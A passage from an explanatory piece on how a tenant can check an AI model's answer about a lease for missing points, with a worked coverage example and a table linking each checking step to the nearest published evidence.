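3. Ask about the missing point by name. The tenant asks, "What would I owe if I left after six months?" A model can reply to "Is there anything else?" with a few minor extras or a reassuring no, but a named question makes it much harder to skip the point.
4. Read one independent source. Suppose the tenant opens the city's guide for renters, which explains what happens if a roommate stops paying (point 7) or the apartment isn't ready on time (point 8).

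The tenant now has nine of the ten points. With the housing adviser's weights, coverage rose from 8/18 (0.44) to 0.61 after the third step and 0.83 after the fourth. The tenant still hasn't learned about the landlord's spoken promises (point 10), so finishing the procedure doesn't prove that the list is complete.

No published study appears to have tested the whole procedure, or whether any single step helps readers find omissions in a model's answer. The table gives the closest evidence for each step.

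| Step | Nearest evidence | How well tested |
|---|---|---|
| Write down expected points first | Zhi and colleagues: starting alone improved essays with 30 minutes and worsened them with 10 | Partly; people worked alone but didn't have to write a list |
| Compare the list with the answer | Martin-Boyle and colleagues: an automatic comparison lowered trust but didn't change editing | Not tested with a reader's own list |
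| Ask about named points | Fox and colleagues: separate checks for named facts helped model judges find omissions | Not tested on readers |
| Read an independent source | Bink and colleagues: people who opened a search result were right more often | Correlation only |

The first two steps can backfire. If the tenant had written only "total cost, subletting, insurance", the answer would have contained all three and might have looked complete. Similarly, people in the student study tended to accept answers that matched what they already expected. A short list is useful when it exposes a gap, but a perfect match mostly shows that the answer covers what the tenant had already thought of.

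A tenant in the landlord's office with ten minutes to decide should probably ask the model right away instead of making notes first, since starting alone made things worse when time was short. Checking an independent source is the step most worth keeping, because it can supply a point that the tenant and the model both missed.
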